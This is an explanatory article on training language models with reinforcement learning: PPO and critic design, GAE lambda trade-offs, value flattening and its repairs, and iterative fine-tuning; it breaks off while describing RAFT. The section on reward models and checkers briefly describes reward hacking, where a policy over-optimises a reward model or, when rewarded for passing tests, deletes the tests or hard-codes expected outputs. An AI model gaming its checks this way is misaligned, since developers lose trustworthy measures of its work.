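# PPO, iterative fine-tuning and Monte-Carlo value estimation for training language models against a reward

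## What is being optimised, and what an optimiser must decide

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and an update makes better-rated behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and, in most recipes, to imitate example responses. Imitation requires someone to write a good response, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise one. For a mathematics problem with a known result, a few lines of code can be enough.

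The approach became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a network fitted to people's preferences. Later work followed the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022). According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI fitted the scoring network on 33,000 prompts and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) places a second wave between 2023 and 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and similar models learned long chains of reasoning from a score that marked only whether the final result was right or wrong.

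### One prompt, one answer, one score

A language model works in tokens, fragments of text often shorter than a word. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampler draws one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The complete response is the *answer*. The model is a *policy*, a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, and training changes this policy.

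Researchers usually treat text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of acting in steps. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) defines the state $s_t$ as the prompt plus the tokens produced before step $t$, and the action as the next token $y_t$. The new state is the old one with that token appended, so only the sampling of the token is random. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is $R(x,y)$, the score of the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.

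This problem is unusually convenient by the standards of reinforcement learning, because we can return to any point in an answer by feeding the partial answer back into the model. A robot that drops a cup cannot go back to the moment before. One family of methods depends on this property. It holds less well once the policy calls tools or browses the web, because, as Zhang points out, the same text can then go with different hidden states of the outside environment.

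The problem can also be described more coarsely, with the whole answer as a single action and the prompt as the only state. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) contains both descriptions. The best policy is the same under either, but only the token-level description lets training treat one token of an answer differently from another. Practitioners mix the two freely. Even those who work token by token normally skip discounting (counting later rewards for less). The score applies to the whole answer, and Lambert sees no principled reason to give its early tokens less weight than its late ones.

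### The objective and the penalty for drifting

Training starts from a model that already writes fluently, and the objective contains a term meant to keep it that way:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalised.

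To estimate the divergence, one samples an answer from the policy and subtracts its log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy. Suppose the policy gives a token probability 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.01. The log of that ratio is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.05 the penalty for the token is about 0.15 units of reward. The penalty is close to zero for tokens that are likely under both models. Some implementations subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, and others add it as a separate term in the loss.

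The objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(R/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy solves it a little under 3% of the time at $\beta=1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. Real training approaches this optimum only roughly. An answer that the reference model could never produce keeps a probability of zero at any $\beta$.

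The recommended size of the penalty has changed over the years. In *Lecture 10* of a course built on the textbook, Lambert explains that the first RLHF work on language models used a controller that kept adjusting $\beta$ to hit a target divergence, while later work moved to small fixed values and then often to no penalty. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched four values between 0.1 and 0.0001 for their mathematics runs with PPO and chose the smallest. *KTAE* (2025) reports that recent work on mathematical reasoning typically sets $\beta$ to zero, and Lambert lists the large 2026 models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as trained without the penalty. In TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, Lambert and co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they left it out. Whether the penalty can safely be left out depends largely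 on where the reward comes from.

### Reward models and checkers

A *reward model* is a network trained on preference judgements. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the network is trained to score the preferred one higher. It can score almost anything, including qualities nobody could write a test for, such as the tone of a letter or the usefulness of a summary. But the score is a prediction of what raters would think, fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and it can be wrong. An optimiser that pushes hard on the score will tend to find answers that the reward model overrates, until quality falls while the score keeps rising (over-optimisation).

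When the length limit cuts an answer off, the reward model has to score a kind of text that was not in its training data, and Lambert warns that its scores become unpredictable. The remedy is to run the reward model only on answers that reached their end marker and to give the rest a fixed penalty.

A *checker* is a program that marks an answer right or wrong. For the MATH dataset of competition problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues used scripts that extract the final result from an answer, compare it with the known result, and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They also tried a reward of −1 for answers that exceeded the length limit, but saw no improvement. Lambert judges rewards of this kind much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, which fits with the KL penalty disappearing from reasoning work.

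Checkers are much less prone to being gamed, but they are not immune, because what a checker tests can differ from what its designer wanted. A checker that compares final results will pass an answer that reached the right number through bad reasoning. The gap is wider with code. *Training Pipeline*, a set of Calvin University course slides, gives two examples: a policy rewarded for passing tests can delete the tests or write the expected outputs into the program.

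### Two meanings of "sparse reward"

The literature on these methods complains constantly of sparse rewards, and it uses the phrase for two different problems.

"Sparse" sometimes means that the reward comes only at the end of the answer, so one number has to serve for every token. Rewards from reward models and from checkers are both normally sparse in this sense. The difficulty grows as answers get longer. Zhang gives about 500 tokens for an answer to a grade-school word problem and 10,000 to over 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

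At other times it means that the reward is zero for nearly all answers. This depends on both the prompt and the policy, and the useful measure is the *pass rate* $p$, the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that the checker marks right. If $p$ is 1% and a training run samples eight answers to the prompt, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the identical zeros give no basis for preferring one answer over another. A reward model hardly ever causes this problem, because it gives even two poor answers slightly different scores.

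Distinguishing a reward that comes only at the end of a response from no reward at all clears up some apparent disagreements. Zhang describes a reward model's score as a dense signal. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) calls the same arrangement very sparse, because intermediate tokens receive no feedback apart from the KL penalty. Both descriptions are defensible. A better way to divide the reward among the tokens addresses the problem of a reward that comes only at the end, but it can't help when there is no reward to divide.

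### Values, advantages and the policy gradient

Dividing up the reward requires a measure of how well an unfinished answer is going. The *value* of a partial answer, $V(s_t)$, is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from there. With a right-or-wrong checker, the value is the probability that the finished answer will be right, and the value at the prompt is the pass rate.

The *advantage* of a token is how much better it did than expected at that point. Appending a token leads to exactly one new state, so the advantage is the change in value, $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. At the last token, the actual reward replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. The same definition works for a whole reasoning step. *Credit assignment* is the task of deciding which part of an answer earned the reward, and knowing the true advantages would solve it. But nobody knows the true values, so every method either estimates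 them or works without them.

The update itself comes from the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that expected reward rises. Leaving the KL term aside, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\big(R(x,y)-b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The factor on the right is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely in its context. The bracket in front scales the step in that direction and reverses it when negative. The gradient of expected reward is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to list. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the sum can be rewritten as an average over answers sampled from the policy, which a batch of $B$ answers is enough to estimate. The reward appears only as a number, so we don't need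 to differentiate through the checker, and any program that prints 0 or 1 can be used.

The term $b(s_t)$ is the *baseline*, the reward expected at that point. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged because probabilities sum to one, so raising one token's probability must lower others. If the policy has two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, increasing the likelier option's logit raises that option's log-probability at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the other's at a rate of 0.7. Weighted by how often each option is sampled, the effects are 0.7 × 0.3 and −0.3 × 0.7, which cancel. The baseline multiplies both effects by the same number, so they still cancel, provided the baseline does not depend on which token is sampled next.

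The baseline does change how noisy the estimates are. Suppose a reward model scores two answers 10 and 11. With no baseline, both get a strong push upwards, and the better one wins out only over many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, one gets −0.5 and the other +0.5, so a single pair already pushes the worse answer down and the better one up. Lambert notes that estimates are noisiest where most rewards are 0 or 1 with little in between, which is the case in nearly all work with checkers. In theory, the advantage is the weight that gives the lowest variance, provided it can be computed accurately.

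### A three-step example

A model might answer a mathematics problem correctly in three steps, by restating the problem, finding the key substitution and then doing the arithmetic. Suppose the true value is 0.4 at the prompt, 0.4 after step one and 0.9 after step two, and the final reward is 1.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Credit if all tokens share one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
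| One | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Two | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Three | 0.9 | 1 (the reward) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The advantages add up to 0.6, which is the reward minus the value at the prompt. Step two accounts for most of that increase, so it gets most of the credit. The last column shows a method that uses only the value at the prompt as its baseline and gives every token the same score, so the restatement gets as much credit as the insight.

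Uniform credit is wrong for a single answer, but the errors cancel over many answers. Of the answers that begin with the same step one, 40% end right and earn +0.6, while 60% end wrong and earn −0.4. The average is zero, which is step one's true advantage. Of the answers that share the first two steps, 90% end right, so step two's average credit is 0.5, also its true advantage. Step three gets 0.5 too much credit, but it would get the same surplus whatever the policy wrote there, so the surplus acts as a baseline and cancels. Uniform credit therefore adds noise but no systematic error, and the practical question is how many samples are needed to average out the noise.

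The pattern in this example is realistic. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success after each step of their model's answers to MATH problems and found that most steps barely changed it. In the answer they use as an illustration, only one early step mattered, and after it the model always reached the correct answer.

All these numbers are specific to one version of the policy. If the policy learns through training to make the substitution routinely, the value at the prompt rises and the same step two has a much smaller advantage. Value estimates therefore become outdated as the policy improves.

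### Where the methods differ

Anyone building an optimiser on these quantities must decide which samples to learn from, how to assign credit within each one, how often to draw new ones, and how to limit drift. The policy gradient assumes *on-policy* samples, drawn from the current version of the policy. But sampling long answers is slow, so most training systems reuse a batch for several updates or let the sampler lag slightly behind the policy being trained. Drift can therefore mean distance from the reference model or distance from the policy that produced the batch. Lambert reports that the second kind is now the one that breaks training for agents that take many turns with tools.

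PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns from both good and bad answers. It assigns credit to each token using a *critic*, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict values. It resamples after a few gradient steps and limits drift by clipping the updates, often with a KL penalty as well. Iterative fine-tuning keeps only the answers with the highest rewards and trains on all their tokens, as if the answers were human-written examples. It resamples after each full round of training and limits drift mainly through the length of each round. Monte-Carlo methods can keep the rest of PPO's procedure but replace the critic with the average reward of several samples. These are either $G$ answers to the same prompt, which give one baseline for the entire answer, or $K$ *continuations* of a partial answer, extra samples used only to estimate the value at that point.

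## Training with PPO and a learned critic

PPO alternates between generating answers and learning from them. One iteration on a language model runs in this order:

1. The sampler draws $B$ answers from the current policy and stores the probability the policy gave to each token.
2. A reward model or a checker scores every answer.
3. If the run uses a KL penalty, the reference model processes the same answers, and the training program computes the gap in log-probability at each token.
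4. The critic predicts a value for every partial answer.
5. The program combines rewards and predictions into one advantage per token and keeps these numbers fixed for the rest of the iteration.
6. The policy takes a few gradient steps on the clipped objective, each on a slice of the batch.
7. The critic takes gradient steps that move its predictions towards the rewards, and the program discards the answers.

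The critic usually begins as a copy of the language model with a new output layer, the *value head*, which produces a single number instead of token probabilities. One pass over an answer gives a value prediction at every token.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this method to train two models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In each iteration, they sampled eight answers of up to 8,192 tokens for each of 64 mathematics problems, and the policy took two gradient steps, each on 256 answers. The critic had four times the policy's learning rate and trained alone for the first 20 batches. PPO can also run with one answer per problem, because the critic already supplies a baseline.

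Li and colleagues set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to zero, as is done in many recent mathematics runs. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward at each token makes intermediate rewards nonzero, so the critic has to predict future penalties as well as the final score. The safe way to choose $\beta$ is to search over a few values, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did.

### Clipped policy updates

Let $\mu$ be the version of the policy that generated the batch, and let $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\mu(y_t\mid s_t)$ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With $\hat A_t$ as the estimated advantage, PPO maximises

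$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

Before the first gradient step, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the plain policy gradient. Later steps reuse answers sampled before the policy changed, and clipping limits how far these steps can move it. At $\epsilon=0.2$, the value Li and colleagues used, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient for tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 70% of its old probability, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the update still pushes the probability back up.

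Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves, because all tokens share the same parameters and an update for one token can push another past the boundary. Each extra pass over the batch makes this more likely and relies on advantages computed before the policy changed. Recent recipes therefore make few passes. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses each batch of 1,024 answers once, in four gradient steps. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes one pass for the policy and two for the critic, because the values the critic predicts change as the policy does.

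A relative limit also treats tokens unevenly. At $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.5 can reach 0.6, while a token with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Qi and colleagues adopted DPPO, a variant that limits the change in the probability itself. They compared the two methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so any sound optimiser should reach nearly full reward. The reward rose and then collapsed with ordinary clipping, but stayed stable with DPPO. They tested one small model on a deliberately artificial task, and Li and colleagues made large gains with ordinary clipping. But the collapse happened at a setting that keeps the critic's errors from biasing the update, so some failed PPO runs probably have causes other than the critic.

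### Lambda and the credit each step receives

PPO computes its advantages by *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which starts from the change in predicted value as the answer grows by one token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here $V_\phi$ is the critic, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $r_t$ is zero until the last token, where it is the final reward $R$. The value after the last token is set to zero. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much credit a token gets for later $\delta$ terms. At $\lambda=0$ a token gets only its own $\delta_t$, which is pure bootstrapping. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $R-V_\phi(s_t)$.

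The three-step answer from the previous section had true values of 0.4 at the prompt, 0.4 after step one and 0.9 after step two, and it earned a reward of 1. The table shows the advantages for a perfect critic and for one that predicts 0.5 instead of 0.9 after step two.

| Critic | $\lambda$ | Step one | Step two | Step three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
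| Faulty | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Faulty | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With a perfect critic, $\lambda=0$ recovers the true advantages, and $\lambda=1$ gives steps one and two equal credit. With the faulty critic, $\lambda=0$ wrongly gives more credit to the routine arithmetic (0.5) than to the insight (0.1).

Sampling more answers doesn't fix this, because step two's estimate is 0.1 in every answer that contains it, whether the answer ends right or wrong. At $\lambda=1$, however, step two's estimate averages to its true advantage of 0.5 over many answers, whatever the critic predicts after step two.

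$\lambda$ trades bias against noise. A low $\lambda$ replaces much of the randomness from sampling the remaining tokens with the critic's prediction, which introduces any error in that prediction. At $\lambda=1$, all of that randomness remains and the critic serves only as a baseline, so a bad critic slows training but doesn't bias the gradient.

The trade-off depends heavily on response length because $\lambda$ applies once per token. Only the last $\delta$ contains the actual reward. At $\lambda=0.95$, its weight in a token's advantage estimate is 0.6% if the token is 100 tokens from the end, and below one part in $10^{22}$ if it is 1,000 tokens from the end. In long responses, the training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's own predictions.

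Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that several older studies compared $\lambda=1$ only with values low enough to drown out the reward. One of these was Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 2025 open-source project. Its developers argued that plain PPO without a KL penalty is enough for stable training at scale, according to Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*. Venkatraman and colleagues also report that the DeepSeek-R1 paper, which did much to popularise training without a critic, compared only $\lambda=0.95$ and $\lambda=1$. So a bad result at 0.95 on answers thousands of tokens long is weak evidence against PPO.

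Venkatraman and colleagues tried a value much closer to 1, $\lambda=0.999888$, which a coarse search over 0.9, 0.95 and 1 would miss. It preserves 40% of the reward's weight at the first token of an 8,192-token answer. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, it gave clearly higher rewards than $\lambda=1$, averaged over two runs.

VAPO, a 2025 recipe for long reasoning, makes the choice automatic by tying $\lambda$ to the answer's length $L$:

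$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The weight of the last $\delta$ at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length. Qi and colleagues tested this on their 1,460 problems. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on the unseen problems of the AIME 2025 competition peaked and then fell. At $\lambda=1$ accuracy did not fall like this, but learning was slower. The length-adaptive rule with $\alpha=0.4$, which leaves about 8% of the reward's weight at the first token, gave the best compromise. Shen and colleagues use $\alpha=1.5$, which leaves about 51%, so there is little agreement yet on how far to trust a critic.

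### Training the critic

The critic minimises the squared distance between its predictions and a target $\hat V_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat V_t\big)^2\Big],\qquad \hat V_t=\hat A_t+V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_t)$$

where $\phi_{\text{old}}$ are the critic's parameters from before the update. If the program computes the target with $\lambda=1$, it is simply $R$ at every token. The mean minimises squared error, so when 40% of the answers from some point end right, the best prediction there is 0.4. No single answer shows the critic this number. It gets zeros and ones and has to average them across similar partial answers.

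With $\lambda$ below 1, the target contains the critic's own earlier predictions. Qi and colleagues found that this also corrupts a common diagnostic, *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the target that the critic predicts. Against a bootstrapped target, it rose almost to 1 while training remained unstable, because the critic was predicting its own earlier outputs. It is better to measure explained variance against the rewards that answers actually earned. VC-PPO, another 2025 method for long reasoning, uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic's target and the policy's advantages. Qi and colleagues did the same, with $\lambda=1$ for the target and 0.99 for the advantages, and training became faster and more stable.

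Two other defaults were harmful in the same experiments. An ordinary value head can predict any number, even when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues passed its output through a function that confines it to the reward range, which removed extreme predictions and stabilised training. They also stopped normalising advantages, which many implementations do by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the policy solves 99% of its problems and the critic correctly predicts 0.99, a rare failure gets an advantage of −0.99, and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.1 turns this into −9.9. Normalisation therefore enlarges updates when they should be shrinking because the policy has little left to learn. On a larger dataset of 40,300 problems, the gain from dropping normalisation was modest, probably because training had not yet converged.

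The start of training needs care because the value head is new while the rest of the critic is already trained. In a 35-billion-parameter model, Shen and colleagues found that the head accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates, although it had only 2,048 parameters. Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold, so a large head gradient also slows learning in the rest of the network. Clipping occurred on 99.7% of steps at the usual threshold of 1 and on 12.5% at a threshold of 10, but the final loss was about the same. Initializing the head with much smaller values had a clearer effect and reduced the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45.

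*Critic pretraining* fits the critic to sampled answers before the policy starts to change. VC-PPO samples these answers from the initial policy. Shen and colleagues found that only 5.0% of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were right, compared with 61.8% for a policy late in training. A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's answers therefore learns to predict that long answers will fail. Pretraining on answers from policies of different strengths gave more accurate early predictions and a better final policy, though the two pretraining sets also differed in size. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from a critic warm-up on their small problem set, but used 15 warm-up iterations in larger runs.

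Many recipes leave answers that hit the length limit out of training altogether. *EasyPPO* (Gonzalez, 2026) leaves them out of the policy's update but keeps them for the critic, which otherwise can't learn that a rambling answer will hit the limit. It also gives prompts with noisy rewards less weight in the critic's loss, and uses smaller critic batches so that an outlier affects fewer answers. Its best validation scores were higher than PPO's by 14.89% on coding problems with graded scores, 2.28% on competition mathematics and 9.47% on multi-step search. These are relative gains, so the improvement on mathematics is small.

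### What goes wrong on long answers

VC-PPO and VAPO both treated the critic as the cause of PPO's trouble with long reasoning, and most later recipes borrow from them. Their fixes have not always worked for other researchers. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran VAPO as a baseline on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. On the smaller model, VAPO averaged 32.0% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.6% for plain PPO. On the larger model, it matched PPO.

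Wang and colleagues then checked whether a standard critic can tell good steps from bad ones. They stopped answers at nine points between 10% and 90% of their length and sampled 128 continuations from each point, about 5.9 million in total across two methods and five stages of training. The share of continuations that reached a correct answer gave a Monte-Carlo value estimate, which Kazemnejad and colleagues use for training in place of a critic. The critic correctly predicted whether this value would rise or fall between neighbouring points 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one answer, after the policy wrote the false claim "The only solution is x=0", the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

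Li and colleagues called a version of this failure *value flattening*. Their Monte-Carlo estimates jumped at particular steps while the critic's predictions barely moved. During training, the critic became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less and less within each answer. Flattening also appeared in FrozenLake, a toy maze where researchers can compute the true values, and it was worse in larger mazes.

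Li and colleagues give two explanations. The first comes from the loss. With $R$ as the target at every token, $v_t$ as the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ as the average prediction over the answer,

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalises any variation. In the three-step example, the true values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 give a loss of 0.24, while a flat prediction of 0.57 has the same average and a loss of 0.19. Over enough answers that share the same beginnings, the true values would still give a lower average loss. But a long partial answer almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to learn the true values by generalising, and the flat solution is easier to find.

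The second explanation is that neighbouring partial answers are redundant. They differ by one token, and the critic represents them almost identically. Their gradients therefore point in nearly the same direction, so raising the critic's prediction at one token also raises it at nearby tokens.

Training can still work with a flat critic, which at $\lambda=1$ serves as a baseline that reflects how hard the prompt is. But a flat critic cannot identify which part of the answer mattered, even though that is the reason to have one. GRPO, the most widely used method without a critic, samples several answers to a prompt, uses their average reward as the baseline and gives all tokens of an answer the same credit. If PPO's critic is flat, the two methods should perform about equally. Their average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks, shown in percent in the table below, are never more than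 1.7 points apart.

| Experiment | Before training | PPO | GRPO | PPO with repaired critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 4B | 18.0 | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues, 8B | 23.6 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, 4B | 18.0 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B | 23.1 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

### Repairs

Li and colleagues' fix, SP³O, trains the critic on only three points in each answer, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. Answers of 6,144 tokens or more get a fourth point at 95%. The critic's within-answer error, measured against Monte-Carlo estimates, fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. Using up to eight points worked about as well as using three, but with 16 or 64 the results returned most of the way to those of ordinary PPO. The fourth point nearly eliminated repetitive text, cutting the repetition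 score from 18.33 to 1.12.

One control experiment fits the explanation badly. Three randomly placed points per answer should relax the variance penalty as much as three fixed ones, but accuracy with random points was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that spacing matters, but it might also mean that consistent positions help for some reason not yet identified.

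Wang and colleagues changed the form of the critic's prediction instead. When the reward is 0 or 1, each new token is a piece of evidence about whether the answer will end right, and Bayes' rule makes such evidence additive in log-odds, the logarithm of $V/(1-V)$:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}-\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}=\log\frac{\Pr(y_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{\Pr(y_t\mid s_t,R=0)}$$

In the running example, step two raises the value from 0.4 to 0.9. The right-hand side is then $\log 13.5$, so the policy writes this step 13.5 times as often in answers that end up right as in answers that end up wrong. Tracking-value PPO (TPPO) has the critic output one increment per token, adds up the increments, and converts the sum to a probability with a sigmoid. It still trains the critic only on the final reward, using a cross-entropy loss, which suits probabilities better than squared error.

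The policies improved by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO, a surprisingly large gain given how little better the critic became at predicting the direction of change. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy, TPPO's critic predicted the direction correctly 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for a standard critic with the same loss. The accuracy of the advantages' signs, measured during full training runs, improved much more, by 15 to 20 points. Some of this improvement may come from the sigmoid alone. With a 0-or-1 reward and $\lambda=1$, the advantage is $R-V$, so any critic confined between 0 and 1 gives every token the right sign, while an unbounded critic can get it wrong. That would agree with what Qi and colleagues found when they bounded their critic. The sigmoid can't explain all of TPPO's gain over PPO, because in Wang and colleagues' ablation a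 standard critic with a sigmoid and cross-entropy loss beat ordinary PPO but still trailed TPPO.

The table also shows how much plain PPO baselines can differ between papers. The starting models scored nearly the same in both experiments, on benchmarks with the same names, but plain PPO scored eleven points higher in Li and colleagues' 8B run than in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues' 48.5% even exceeded the 45.9% that Wang and colleagues got with their repaired critic. The training problems differed, and perhaps the tuning did too. Because Wang and colleagues measured their eight-point gain against the weaker PPO run, it does not establish that practitioners need the new critic.

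Liu and colleagues tested whether the critic has to be as large as the policy. A single critic with 0.6 billion parameters usefully guided an 8-billion-parameter policy, though less well than a full-sized critic did. A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic failed with a 14-billion-parameter policy. Averaging two small critics barely helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same data and made nearly the same predictions. Liu and colleagues then split the answers to each prompt between the critics, so that both trained on every prompt but on different answers. With this change, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy, and using more than two added little.

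The complete method, AsyPPO, scored over 6% higher than classic PPO with a 4-billion-parameter policy and about 3% higher with 8 and 14 billion, while using less memory. It also skips the policy update at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, on the theory that these tokens carry little information. Skipping them added about six points by itself in runs that reused every batch four times, so better value estimates do not explain all of AsyPPO's gains.

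A critic is only needed during training, so it can use information that the policy must not have. Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critic the reference solution. Without it, a critic has to work out much of a mathematics problem before it can evaluate a partial attempt, even though the problem in principle determines the answer. The policy gradient stays unbiased at $\lambda=1$ as long as the extra information does not depend on what the policy goes on to write. The critic can therefore use a fixed solution, or other answers to the same prompt with their rewards, but not the reward of the answer it is evaluating.

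They compared such *privileged* critics with ordinary ones using a 4-billion-parameter model, and training with the privileged critic gave the highest reward in all four experiments. The largest gain came on Sudoku, where the policy filled one cell per turn and the critic saw the solved grid. An ordinary critic did worse there than GRPO's group average. On a program-reasoning task, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, but a critic that saw three other answers and their rewards did better than it.

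Where no such information is available, Venkatraman and colleagues suggest blending the critic's prediction with the group average. Their baseline, TETHER, starts as the group average alone and gives the critic more weight as its predictions of past rewards improve. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried, but did worse than the group average on Sudoku.

Qi and colleagues found that a privileged critic can be risky. On their set of 1,460 problems, showing the critic the reference answer sped up learning, but accuracy on AIME 2025 also peaked and declined earlier. On their set of 40,300 problems, it helped throughout. When a model assigned the reward by grading answers against a written rubric, showing the critic the rubric improved the critic's predictions but not the policy.

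Qi and colleagues' full recipe, BPCO, combines the bounded critic, separate and length-adaptive $\lambda$, unnormalised advantages and DPPO clipping. They tested it with one answer per prompt against a group-average method that drew 16, keeping the total number of answers the same. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about equally well with the other. On one of the large models, a run with both $\lambda$ fixes but an unbounded critic and normalised advantages stopped improving on AIME 2025 within 100 steps. Bounding the critic and removing the normalisation take only a few lines of code, so they are the obvious first changes to try on a failing run.

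In the largest-scale test so far, Shen and colleagues trained a 397-billion-parameter model with their critic and with a modern GRPO variant. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 87.3% with the critic and 85.1% with the GRPO variant. On the 35-billion model the gain was 4.1 points, which fell to about 2.6 when they turned off a component that uses the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. With one answer per prompt, the critic reached 80.9%, compared with 70.4% for the best method without a critic, and the methods without a critic declined after early gains. These runs updated the policy with CISPO, a relative of PPO that clips the probability ratio but keeps every token's gradient. Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat training with different random seeds, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

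## Training by repeated sampling, selection and fine-tuning

Iterative fine-tuning does without the critic, the advantages and the clipping. One round runs like this:

1. Sample $n$ answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score every answer.
3. Keep the best answer to each prompt, or every answer whose score passes a threshold.
4. Remove duplicates and, in some recipes, cap the number of answers kept per prompt.
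5. Fine-tune on the kept answers with the ordinary next-token loss, $-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new policy, and stop when the score on held-out prompts stops rising.

The loss in step 5 is the same one developers already use to train models to imitate human-written examples, so only the sampler and the filter are new.

### Five variants

*Expert iteration* is the oldest of these methods. In Anthony and colleagues' 2017 version, the "expert" was the policy assisted by tree search, and the policy learned to imitate the expert's choices. Most language-model versions replace the search with plain sampling and a filter, and many papers call this *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) sampled 96 answers to each grade-school mathematics problem, dropped the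 wrong and duplicate ones, and added the rest to the answers from earlier rounds.

*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward model to choose the top answer to each prompt and discards the rest. Each round used a batch of 2,048 prompts instead of the whole training set, which kept the rounds short.

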